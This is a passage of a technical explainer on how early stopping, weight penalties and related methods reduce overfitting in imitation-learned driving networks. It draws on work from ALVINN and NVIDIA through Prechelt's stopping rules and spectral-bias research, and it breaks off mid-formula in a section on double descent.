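# Early stopping, weight limits and dropout in driving networks: how they reduce overfitting and what they cannot guarantee

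## How a driving network is trained and how it overfits

A driving network is a neural network that converts sensor data, or a description of the scene around a car, into steering, speed or a planned path. Most driving networks learn by imitation. Engineers record a person driving, then adjust the network until its outputs are close to what the driver did. A network with many weights (adjustable numbers) can fit the recordings too closely, so that it reproduces chance details, such as a driver's brief drift towards the kerb, and predicts less accurately on new drives than it could. This is called overfitting. Three common ways to reduce it are early stopping, which ends training when error on held-out recordings stops improving; limits or penalties on the size of the weights; and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

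End-to-end learning, in which a trained system handles everything from sensor input to driving decisions, now steers commercial vehicles as well as research ones. TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026) describes its use by the London company Wayve and the carmaker Tesla. Waymo, which sells driverless rides in about a dozen cities, uses it alongside hand-written rules and maps, and told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

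### Learning from recorded driving

Imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, is a form of supervised learning: every training example comes with its answer attached. The example is an observation, usually a camera image, and the answer is the action that the expert driver took at that moment. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write the task as a minimisation. Given N recorded pairs of an observation oᵢ and an action aᵢ, find the weights θ of a network F that make

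Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

as small as possible. The weights are the adjustable numbers on the connections between the network's units, and the loss ℓ measures how far the output lies from the recorded action. A usual choice is the squared difference, under which an error twice as large counts four times as much.

Training starts from arbitrary weights and improves them by gradient descent. The computer runs a batch of recorded frames through the network and works out the loss L. An algorithm called backpropagation then gives, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone changed. Each weight then moves a small step against its slope:

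w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. One pass through all the training frames is an epoch, and training usually takes many. Nothing in the procedure separates the part of the driver's steering that the road required from the part that was accident. Both lower the loss equally well when the network reproduces them.

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes an early neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. It had 1,217 inputs (a 30-by-32 camera image, a coarser laser range image and one unit for road brightness), 29 hidden units, and an output layer in which 45 units each represented a different turn curvature. It trained for 40 epochs on 1,200 computer-generated road images, with the correct curve calculated for each scene. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, also by Pomerleau, describes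 a later version that learned to copy a person, training for about five minutes on live camera images while someone drove the van at about 4 miles per hour. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) counts ALVINN as the first use of imitation learning for end-to-end control, a description that fits the later version better than the 1989 one.

NVIDIA revived the idea with much more data. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of driving data and trained a nine-layer network with about 250,000 parameters to minimise the mean squared error between its steering command and the driver's. They expressed steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius, because r becomes infinite on a straight road while 1/r passes smoothly through zero.

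That network only followed roads, and a person had to take over to turn from one road into another. Codevilla and colleagues traced this problem to the recordings, where the same image of a junction can precede a left turn on one drive and a right turn on another, so the image does not determine the action. If half the drives turn left (−1) and half turn right (+1), the single prediction that minimizes squared loss is 0, which means driving straight ahead, although no driver did that. They added a command such as "turn right at the next intersection" as an input, and their network output acceleration as well as steering. In 2026, driving networks typically take in camera images, the car's own motion and sometimes a route or a text prompt, and they output a planned path. The open model in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) uses two front-camera frames, speed and optional route points,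 while NVIDIA's Alpamayo, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes it, produces written reasoning along with the path.

### Three errors and the gap between them

Training error is the average loss on the frames used to set the weights. Validation error is the average loss on held-out frames that engineers use to make choices, such as how large a network to use or when to stop training. Test error is the average loss on frames used for neither purpose. The test set has to be separate because making choices with the validation frames biases the validation error. If engineers train twenty networks and keep the one with the lowest validation error, that network will tend to have done well on those frames partly by chance, so its validation error will somewhat underestimate its error on new frames.

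Test error is usually higher than training error because the weights were fitted to the training frames, so some gap is normal. A network overfits when it fits accidental details of those frames so closely that its error on new data from the same source is higher than necessary. The usual sign is that test error rises while training error keeps falling.

The junction shows how this can happen. Without a command input, no general rule can predict the turn from the image. A flexible enough network can still push its training error below that of the straight-ahead answer by associating left turns with incidental details of the frames where drivers turned left, such as a parked van or a low sun. That association doesn't help on the next drive, when the van is somewhere else. Pomerleau encountered a different version of the problem while training on live images. If the driver ended on a long straight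 stretch, the network received a run of nearly identical frames and could "overlearn recent inputs", losing what it had learned about curves. He kept a store of 200 training images and replaced old ones with new ones of similar steering direction, so that images of a straight road could not replace all the images of curves.

Comparing the number of weights with the number of frames gives only a rough idea of the risk, because neighbouring frames of video are nearly identical and a recording contains far fewer separate situations than images. The layer sizes of the 1989 ALVINN imply about 36,600 connections, against 1,200 training images. The ratio looks far safer for NVIDIA's network, since 72 hours at 10 frames a second would come to about 2.6 million images before any selection. Bojarski and colleagues chose that rate because a higher one would have added very similar images with little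 new information, but even at 10 frames a second, a car travelling at 20 metres a second moves only two metres between frames.

All three errors rest on the assumption that the training, validation and test frames come from the same source, as independent draws from one probability distribution with the same mix of roads, weather, traffic, cameras and drivers. If this holds, the test error is a fair estimate of the average error on further frames from that source, but not necessarily on frames from elsewhere.

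### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

An open-loop test feeds recorded frames to the network and compares each output with what the driver did. The output doesn't affect the next frame, which has already been recorded. In a closed-loop test, the network drives in a simulator or on a road, and each action helps determine the next image. Tampuu and colleagues explain that a network in control has to respond to situations caused by its own driving, while the recordings show how the expert responded to situations the expert had caused.

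Pomerleau tested the 1989 ALVINN both open-loop and closed-loop. In the open-loop test, its output was within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time on new images from the same road generator. He then let it steer along a simulated road that scrolled in response, and it stayed on the road for trips of several miles. Finally, it drove the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

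Bojarski and colleagues built their closed-loop simulator out of recorded video. It shifted each frame to approximate the view from wherever the network's steering had put the car. When the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and reset it. Their score, which they called autonomy, charged six seconds for each intervention:

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 s / elapsed time) × 100%

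Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore give 90% autonomy. On a typical road drive from their office in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. A mean squared steering error can't be converted into such a percentage because it doesn't record whether the errors cancel out or push the car steadily to one side. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluation in the field has been moving from offline metrics towards closed-loop benchmarks. The loss minimised in imitation learning is still open-loop, and so is the validation error usually used for early stopping.

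### An example with three frames

Suppose the correct steering depends only on the car's lateral offset from the lane centre, measured in metres and positive to the right. The correct steering is −0.5 times the offset, so a car one metre to the right should steer left by 0.5. The recording has three frames, at offsets −1, 0 and 1, with steering of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.6. Each recorded value is off by 0.1 because of ordinary human error.

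A quadratic has three adjustable numbers, enough to pass through all three points exactly, which gives 0.1 − 0.6x − 0.1x². A straight line has only two and cannot pass through all three points, so the best fit is the line with the least squared error, 0.033 − 0.6x. The test compares each model's output with the correct steering at two new offsets, −0.5 and 0.5.

| Offset | Correct steering | Recorded steering | Quadratic | Line |
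|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.633 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | (test) | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | (test) | −0.225 | −0.267 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.567 |

The quadratic has a training error of 0. It misses at the test offsets by 0.125 and 0.025, so its test error, the mean of the squared misses, is about 0.0081. The line misses the three recorded frames by 0.033, 0.067 and 0.033, which gives a training error of about 0.0022. Its test error is about 0.0036, less than half that of the quadratic. The quadratic's curve fits the driver's slips, which also makes its predictions less accurate at offsets where there was no slip.

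This does not hang on a lucky choice of slips. Three slips of 0.1 can point left or right in eight combinations. Averaged over all eight, the test error is about 0.0072 for the quadratic and 0.0046 for the line, and in no combination does the quadratic do better. (If the test frames had slips of their own, independent of these, both averages would rise by about 0.01, and the order would stay the same.)

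Engineers use early stopping, weight limits and dropout to make it harder for a network to fit every recorded point. They accept a higher training error in the hope of a lower test error. The correct rule itself has a training error of 0.01 on these frames, higher than that of either fitted model, so a low training error is not a good goal in itself. Restricting a network too much causes underfitting. For example, a model that returns the same steering at every offset misses the dependence on offset altogether, and has a training error of about 0.24 and a test error of about 0.064. Engineers normally use validation error to decide how strongly to restrict a network. If they used the frames at −0.5 and 0.5 to choose the line over the quadratic, those frames would become validation data, and they would need new frames to measure test error fairly.

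In closed loop, if the car moves sideways in proportion to its steering, it settles where the model's output is zero. This is about 0.06 metres right of centre with the line and about 0.16 metres right with the quadratic. The better open-loop model also drives better here, but small errors have little chance to compound in a system this simple.

### Two questions about a trained network

Held-out frames can show how large the error is on new data from the same source, which is the error the three controls directly address. How the car behaves under other conditions, after its own actions have carried it somewhere unfamiliar or on roads unlike the recorded ones, is a separate question. At an offset of 2 metres, the line gives −1.17 where the correct steering is −1.0, an error ten times the one at 0.5 metres. This comparison assumes that the same steering rule still applies at 2 metres, which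 three frames from within a metre of the centre cannot establish.

Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on two hours of driving in one town in the CARLA driving simulator, then ran closed-loop trials there and in a second town excluded from training. Their best network reached its destination in 88% of trials in the first town and 64% in the second. A version trained without random changes to the images, such as altered brightness or added noise, reached it in 80% of trials in the first town and none in the second.

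## Early stopping: the procedure and its stopping rules

Early stopping uses validation error to decide when to end training. It aims to select the weights from around the time that error was lowest. It does not change the network or its loss function. It requires held-out recordings and a rule for ending the run, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the rule.

### The procedure

Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, a practical guide based on a large experiment, sets out the basic technique. With his later refinement of keeping the best weights, it runs as follows:

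1. Split the recordings into a training set and a validation set, for example two to one.
2. Train on the training set alone.
3. Every few epochs, say every five, compute the validation error.
4. If it is the lowest so far, save a copy of the weights over the previous copy.
5. Apply the stopping rule. If its condition does not hold, go back to step 2.
6. When training ends, return the saved copy, not the current weights.

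Step 5 determines how much computing the run uses, and step 4 determines which network comes out of it. A rule that stops late wastes time, but the checkpoint from the low point is still there. A rule that stops too soon can miss a better network altogether. (More checks do make the lowest validation error a slightly more flattering figure, for the same reason that choosing the best of twenty networks does.)

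### Why the first rise is a poor signal

The simplest rule is to stop as soon as validation error is higher than at the previous check. This would work if the error fell smoothly to a single minimum and then rose, as in textbook diagrams, but Prechelt plotted a real curve that had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The curve came from a network with two hidden layers of four units each, learning to classify samples of glass. Four of the minima were lower than every earlier point, and the lowest was at epoch 205. Stopping shortly after the first deep minimum at epoch 45 would have missed a 1.1% improvement in validation error, but training to epoch 400 to get it took about seven times as long.

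Some of the jaggedness comes from training. Gradient descent moves the weights in steps of finite size, and a step that is too long can raise the error until later steps bring it back down. The rest comes from measurement, since a finite validation set only estimates the error on new data. Prechelt found no typical shape for the curves. Some never fell below their first minimum, and others never fell below their third. They seemed to share only that later minima were not hugely different from the first, so in practice one has to decide how much extra training a small improvement is worth.

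### Three classes of stopping rule

Prechelt defined three classes of rule. Write V(t) for the validation error after epoch t and B(t) for the lowest validation error up to that point. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current error exceeds the best so far:

GL(t) = 100 × (V(t) / B(t) − 1)

A generalization loss (GL) rule stops training when the validation error rises more than a set percentage above its lowest value so far. With a threshold of 5, training stops once the error is more than 5% above that value.

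A PQ rule also looks at the training error. Prechelt reasoned that while training error is still falling fast, a rise in validation error has a better chance of reversing. He divided training into strips of k epochs (five in his experiments) and measured progress within each strip, in parts per thousand:

P(t) = 1000 × (mean training error in the strip / lowest training error in the strip − 1)

Training stops at the end of the first strip for which GL(t) / P(t) exceeds a threshold. Fast progress lowers this quotient, so training continues longer.

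A UP rule with setting s stops training when validation error has risen at the ends of s successive strips, regardless of the size of the increases. None of these rules is certain to end a run, so Prechelt also stopped training when progress fell below 0.1 per thousand, or after 3,000 epochs.

Here is an invented run with eight checks.

| Check | Validation error | Lowest so far | GL (%) | Rises in a row |
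|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 3 |

The simple rule stops at the fourth check and returns the weights from the third, with an error of 8.5. GL with threshold 2 does the same. GL with threshold 5 continues past the seventh check, where the loss is 4.8%, then stops at the eighth and returns the weights from the fifth, with an error of 8.4. UP with three successive rises also stops at the eighth check and returns the same weights. These two slower rules train for twice as long and reach an error about 1% lower.

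The PQ rule also uses training errors. Suppose they were 5.2, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8 in the strip before the fourth check. The mean is 5.0 and the lowest is 4.8, so progress is about 42 per thousand. The generalisation loss is 2.4%, so the quotient is 2.4 / 42, or about 0.06, and with a threshold of 0.5 training continues. Suppose that by the sixth check the training error had almost levelled off, at 4.02, 4.01, 4.00, 4.00 and 3.99, while the generalisation loss was still 2.4%. Progress is then about 3.5 per thousand and the quotient is about 0.68, so training stops.

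### Patience

The common setting today is patience. Keras' *callback_early_stopping*, part of the documentation for a software library for building neural networks, defines it as the number of epochs without improvement after which training stops. Another setting, min_delta, fixes the smallest change that counts as an improvement. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, give a formal version. In terms of validation error, a run with patience T stops at the first epoch t, later than T, for which

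V(t − T) ≤ the lowest of V(t − T + 1), …, V(t)

so a tie does not count as an improvement.

Patience is similar to the UP rule, but it compares each error with the best so far, while UP compares it with the error at the previous check. In the run above, both rules stop training at the fourth check when set to one check or one rise, and at the eighth when set to three. They would differ if the errors after 8.4 had been 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6. A patience of three would then stop training, because three checks passed without improvement, but UP with three rises would not, because the error rose only once.

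Keras' default settings differ from the procedure above. *EarlyStopping* has a patience of 0, so training ends at the first epoch without improvement, and the option to restore the best weights is off. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the user then gets the weights from the last training step. In the example, training with a patience of three and this option off would return the network with an error of 9.1.

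The patience needed depends on how noisy the validation curve is and how often it is checked. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, simulated early stopping on 174 completed runs of language models trained repeatedly on small datasets, with a check every 250 or 300 steps. A patience of one check missed the lowest validation loss in 79 runs, by as much as 0.65 nats. Nats are the unit of loss for these models, whose lowest losses on web text were just under 5. A patience of three missed the lowest loss in 10 runs, by up to 0.09 nats, and a patience of five missed it in 2 runs, by at most 0.01. Five checks covered about three epochs on the larger datasets, so a patience of five with one check per epoch would continue training for longer before stopping.

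An engineer can also train for a planned number of epochs, save checkpoints and choose one afterwards. Apicella and colleagues compared this with stopping at a patience of 20 epochs. They trained small classifiers on 26 sets of tabular data for up to 20,000 epochs, then measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell short of the best test score in the run. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, 95% of shortfalls were below about 10% when they chose by validation accuracy after the full run, and below about 20% when they used patience. When they watched validation cross-entropy instead, the figures were about 13% and 17%. Accuracy therefore worked better than cross-entropy for choosing a checkpoint after the full run, but worse for deciding when to stop. A likely reason is that accuracy can stay level for enough epochs to trigger a stop. With a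 much deeper network trained on images under the same loss, patience made little difference. They tested only classifiers, so the percentages don't directly measure the effect on steering. Where time and storage allow, though, choosing afterwards avoids the risk of stopping too early.

### What slower rules gain

Prechelt's experiment is still unusually broad. He used 12 real data sets with between 214 and 7,200 examples, nine for classification and three for predicting numerical values. He split each into training, validation and test sets (50%, 25% and 25%) in three different ways, and trained 12 network layouts three times on each split, for a total of 1,296 runs. The largest single hidden layer had 32 units. He applied all 14 stopping rules to every run, so that variation between runs would not affect the comparison. The table shows eight of the rules, with training time and test error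 relative to GL with threshold 2. The last column gives the share of runs in which a rule matched the lowest validation error found by any of the 14.

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP, 2 rises | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL, threshold 2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP, 3 rises | 1.26 | 1.003 | 63% |
| UP, 4 rises | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL, threshold 5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
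| UP, 6 rises | 2.38 | 0.990 | 74% |
| PQ, threshold 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP, 8 rises | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Switching from UP with two rises to PQ with threshold 3 lowered test error by about 3.5% but took about four times as long. Prechelt advised using a fast rule unless an improvement of that size justified the extra time. For a single run, he found the best trade-offs among UP rules with three, four or six rises. When an engineer will do several runs and keep the best, he preferred GL rules, which more often found the lowest validation error for the time they took.

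Results varied widely between the problems behind these averages. All the GL rules did badly on the building data set, and Prechelt noted that one of its three splits was the only one in the study that was chronological rather than random. Driving recordings are also ordered in time. His networks were tiny by current standards, and the training algorithm updated the weights only once per epoch, so the factor of four may not carry over to a large driving network. He explained the small gains by noting that successive minima are close in error but far apart in training time. That explanation does not depend on network size or the training algorithm, though it needs checking on each new problem.

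### The cost of a validation set

In *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, Prechelt (1998) never trained on the validation examples, so that he could compare the stopping rules cleanly, but he calls this a waste of training data in a real application. He proposes finding a reasonable stopping time, returning the validation examples to the training set and training again from scratch. The second run has no held-out error to monitor. The stopping time also needs converting, because each epoch now contains more weight updates. After a two-to-one split between training and validation frames, the same number of epochs means 50% more updates at a given batch size.

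A small validation set saves data but makes the stopping point erratic. In *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, Dodier fixed the starting weights and a training set of 20 examples for a linear model, then drew 1,000 different validation sets of 20 examples each. Training stopped partway with 701 of them. With 288, validation error rose immediately, so the rule returned the untrained starting weights, and with the other 11 it never rose. Dodier's analysis shows that the most probable stopping point is the same for a small validation set as for an unlimited one. However, stopping points scatter more widely around it when the validation set is small, and this scatter raises the expected error.

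Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, proposed a rule that uses training gradients instead of a validation set to decide when to stop. Even at the best possible weights, chance variation in a finite training set keeps the gradients from being exactly zero. The rule divides the square of each weight's gradient by the variance expected from chance alone, and stops training when the average ratio falls below one. After that, further steps are more likely to fit noise than general patterns. The rule worked acceptably on regression problems and some neural networks. However, its noise estimate assumes that the training examples are independent, and this assumption fails for neighbouring video frames.

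### When data are plentiful

In *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, Amari, Murata and colleagues calculated how much early stopping can reduce error when there are many examples for every weight. They assumed that the examples were independent and that a network of the same form as the one being trained generated the answers. With m weights and n examples, training to the end leaves the average error m/(2n) above the lowest attainable. If an engineer knew the best moment to stop, this excess would fall to (m − ½)/(2n), the same reduction as removing half a weight from the network. For 100 weights and 5,000 examples, it would fall from 0.01 to 0.00995.

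Nobody knows the perfect moment, and finding a good one takes held-out data. If a fraction h of the examples goes into the validation set, the average excess is

(2m − 1) / (4n(1 − h)) + 1 / (4nh)

The first term grows as the training set shrinks, and the second grows as the validation set shrinks and the stopping point varies more. For large m, the best fraction of examples to hold out is about 1/√(2m), which is 7% for 100 weights. Even with that split, the excess is about 14% higher than after training to the end on all the data. If a third of the examples are held out, or only 1%, it is about 50% higher than after full training.

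In simulations with a network of 108 weights, training to the end on all the data gave the best results when there were more than roughly 30 examples per weight, which agreed with the theory. With fewer examples per weight, early stopping reduced the error considerably. Prechelt objected that the theory leaves out the more common case, in which examples are scarce.

NVIDIA's 2016 driving network had roughly 250,000 weights, so thirty examples per weight would be 7.5 million. Its 72 hours of recordings contained at most 2.6 million frames, so by that rough standard early stopping was still worth using. The split formula is less helpful here because, for 250,000 weights, it gives a validation set of 0.14% of the data, or about six minutes of driving, which could hardly represent the roads and weather in the rest of the recordings.

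### Large models since 2025

Recent work on large models concerns language models more than driving networks. It suggests that the number of examples per weight matters less than whether training repeats them. Shin and Kim trained a model with about 272 million weights on artificial text. With 2 million tokens (units of text) and about 65 passes through them, validation loss rose by 2.0 to 5.4 nats on average after its lowest point. With 140 million tokens and almost no repetition, it rose by at most 0.004 nats. Early stopping would have gained almost nothing in the second case, even though the model had only about half a token per weight, far below the 30 examples per weight in the simulations by Amari and colleagues.

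Developers of large language models often train for a fixed number of tokens instead of stopping at the lowest validation loss. Besides the small rise in validation loss, Shin and Kim give another reason for this, which is that more training can improve performance on later tasks even after the loss has stopped falling. The learning rate also usually shrinks on a schedule matched to the planned length, so a run that ends early misses the small updates at the end of the schedule.

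When data are limited and training has to repeat them, validation loss again falls and then rises. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), it reached its minimum at epoch 16 of 100 and rose for the rest of the run. The best number of epochs also depends on the model. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that it fell from 21 to 6 as models grew, and that averaging the outputs of several independently trained models moved the best stopping point later.

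Researchers in this setting often choose the number of epochs before the final run, using validation results from earlier ones. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tuned the number of epochs together with weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. For a model with 300 million weights, the best run at the default decay lasted 8 epochs, and the best with a tuned, much stronger decay lasted 16. Under the stronger decay the loss fell slowly at first and quickly near the end, so judging the run halfway through would have underestimated it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits a formula that recommends both model size and number of epochs for a given amount of data and computing. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) uses "early stopping" in a different sense, to mean ending trial runs once their final loss is predictable. This saves computing when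 comparing settings but does not limit overfitting.

Developers still use stopping rules in fine-tuning, where they adapt an already trained model to a narrower task with less data. *GradES* (2025) notes that validation passes take a lot of compute for large transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Its method skips them and freezes each weight matrix separately once its gradients change by less than a set threshold. The paper reports training 1.57 to 7.22 times as fast, with average accuracy 1.2% higher on language tasks. Because the method uses only training gradients, it can detect when a matrix has nearly stopped changing but not when error on held-out data rises.

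## Why a network stopped early has learned mostly broad trends

Early stopping can reduce overfitting because gradient descent learns some features of the data long before others, and in many data sets it learns chance patterns late. If it learned every feature at the same speed, stopping early would be of little use, because the general patterns would be as incomplete as the chance ones. A model with a single weight is enough to show why this order arises.

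### The order of learning for a quadratic loss

Suppose the loss is a parabola in the weight w:

L(w) = ½ c (w − w*)²

Here w* is the value that fits the training data best, and the curvature c measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of it. The slope is c(w − w*), so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

w ← w − ηc(w − w*)

Each step removes a fraction ηc of the remaining distance to w*. If w starts at zero, its value after t steps is

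w(t) = [1 − (1 − ηc)^t] w*

as long as ηc is below 1. (Above 1 the weight overshoots, and above 2 it moves further away with every step.) With η = 0.1 and 50 steps, a weight with curvature 1 has covered 99.5% of the distance, while a weight with curvature 0.01 has covered 4.9%. The second weight needs about 5,270 steps to get as far as the first did in 50.

A quadratic loss in many weights splits into separate parabolas of this kind, each along a direction given by a fixed combination of weights. For a linear model whose loss is half the mean squared error, the curvature along a direction is the mean square of the matching combination of inputs. An input with a tenth of the spread of another therefore has a hundredth of the curvature. If a model steers by both lateral offset, which varies a lot from frame to frame, and a faint detail of the road surface, it will learn to use the offset first.

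The driver's slips shift w* in every direction, and in each direction the network learns them as fast as the real pattern. They distort the slow weights most, because the variance they cause in a fully trained weight is proportional to 1/c, which makes it a hundred times as large at curvature 0.01 as at curvature 1. Early stopping leaves the slow weights near zero, which helps when they would have learned mostly noise but can also keep the network from learning something the car needs.

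### How close this is to a weight penalty

A penalty on squared weights, which the next section covers as a method, has a similar effect. Adding ½λw² to the loss moves the best weight from w* to

w = [c / (c + λ)] w*

which also shrinks low-curvature weights the most. To compare the two, set λ = 1/(ηt), which is 0.2 for 50 steps of size 0.1.

| Curvature | Share of w* after 50 steps | Share of w* with penalty 0.2 |
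|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 4.8% |

The lecture slides *Introduction to Machine Learning* follow the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville in comparing early stopping with a weight penalty, using a linear model with squared loss and gradient descent from zero. Even in this case, the two methods agree closely only where the curvature is small compared with λ, or so large that neither shrinks the weight much. No single λ makes them match at every curvature. A penalty weak enough to keep 99.5% of the first weight would keep 66% of the last.

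*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that stopping after t steps gives exactly the solution of a penalised problem, but with a different penalty for each direction. In the table, the penalty is about 0.005 for curvature 1 and 0.195 for curvature 0.01. The paper also shows that, no matter when training stops, the expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times the error from using a single penalty of 1/(ηt) in every direction. If both methods are tuned perfectly and their errors are averaged over possible true weights, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the best early-stopped model was only 0.4% worse than the best penalised one.

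Those bounds assume a linear model, very small steps and a start at zero, but a neural network's loss is only roughly quadratic, and its curvature changes as the weights move. In fine-tuning, early stopping keeps the network near its starting weights, while an ordinary weight penalty still pulls them towards zero.

### What networks learn first

One experiment made it look doubtful that real networks learn in the same order. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave a random label to every training photograph in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. An image network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% training accuracy, with the same settings as for the correct labels and only moderately longer training. It scored 9.8% on test images, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet,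 with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

So a network of ordinary size can memorise its entire training set. Yet when trained on the true labels, the CIFAR-10 network classified 85.8% of test images correctly without explicit regularisation, and 89.1% with random cropping and weight decay. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still interprets these results as evidence that good generalisation doesn't require regularisation. Regularisation can still help, though. On ImageNet, test accuracy without regularisation was 59.8% at the end of training and 63.2% at the best checkpoint, compared with 67.2% and 72.6% with weight decay alone. Zhang and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by test accuracy, which makes those figures slightly too high, and they saw no gain from stopping early on CIFAR-10.

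In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues studied the order in which networks fit real and random data. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with noisy versions. When the labels were noisy, validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. They also measured the share of validation images so close to a boundary between classes that an invisible change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. That share rose sharply as the network moved from fitting real examples to fitting noise, which suggests that memorising required a much more complex function.

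In another test, they trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. With random inputs, the examples were about equally hard. If the network simply stored its examples one by one, real examples should also have been about equally hard, so the early learning must have relied on patterns that many examples share.

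In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) defined "simple" more exactly in terms of frequency, meaning how quickly the output changes as the input changes, not as time passes. They trained a six-layer network on 200 points from a curve made of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as large as the lowest.

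They then added wave-shaped noise to the answers in a two-class MNIST task and measured validation error against the clean answers. With high-frequency noise, validation error dipped early, when the network had learned the true classes but not yet the noise, then rose while training error kept falling. Making this noise stronger barely affected the lowest validation error. Stronger low-frequency noise raised it, because the network learned that noise as readily as the classes.

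In driving data, early stopping can therefore filter out errors that change erratically from one situation to the next, such as brief slips, but not smooth, systematic errors. If the expert always drives 20 centimetres left of centre, or the steering sensor has a constant offset, the network will learn that bias along with lane-keeping.

### Later evidence and its limits

Theory connects these experiments to the parabola. A very wide network behaves approximately like a linear model whose directions are smooth or wavy functions of the input. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the bias as the remaining error shrinking faster along the smooth, low-frequency functions. For shallow networks under idealised conditions, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning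 time that grows with the square of the frequency. A pattern that varies ten times as fast then takes a hundred times as long to learn, which matches the ratio between curvatures of 1 and 0.01 in the parabola example.

Networks can learn broad trends before fine detail even when they aren't trained with plain gradient descent. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) cites cases under L-BFGS, an algorithm that uses estimates of curvature to choose its steps. The paper treats this order as an obstacle because networks struggle with problems whose solutions contain both slow and rapid variation. Driving also involves rapid variation. When a light turns from green to red, a small patch of the image changes and the car's action should change completely, but a network stopped too early may have smoothed over that difference.

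Smoothness is also a poor measure of quality in image classifiers. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) confirmed spectral bias in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But they also found that changes which improved CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to produce functions that varied more sharply overall (higher frequencies) and more smoothly only near the examples of each class.

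Some of what a network memorises is useful. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reviews work showing that networks learn general concepts early, but also that high test accuracy can require memorisation. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reviews one reason for this, which is that many data sets contain a large share of examples with features that occur only once. The network has to store each of these examples individually because no shared pattern covers it. In a driving log, one such example could be the only encounter with an overturned lorry. Gradient descent treats it much like a chance quirk of the data, so a run that stops before fitting such quirks may also stop before fitting the lorry example.

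### When test error falls a second time

In some runs, test error falls, rises and then falls again, whereas the simple account predicts only the first fall and the rise. This pattern is called epoch-wise double descent, and OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes it as a regime in which training longer reverses overfitting. It is easiest to produce when some of the training labels are wrong. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 20% of the labels corrupted. Only networks above a certain width showed the second fall, and the narrower ones could not fit the training data.

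Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, explain the pattern with the order of learning itself. For a linear model with many more examples than weights, each direction adds roughly this much to the test error after t steps:

U(t) = S(1 − ηc)^(2t) + N[1 − (1 − ηc)^t]²

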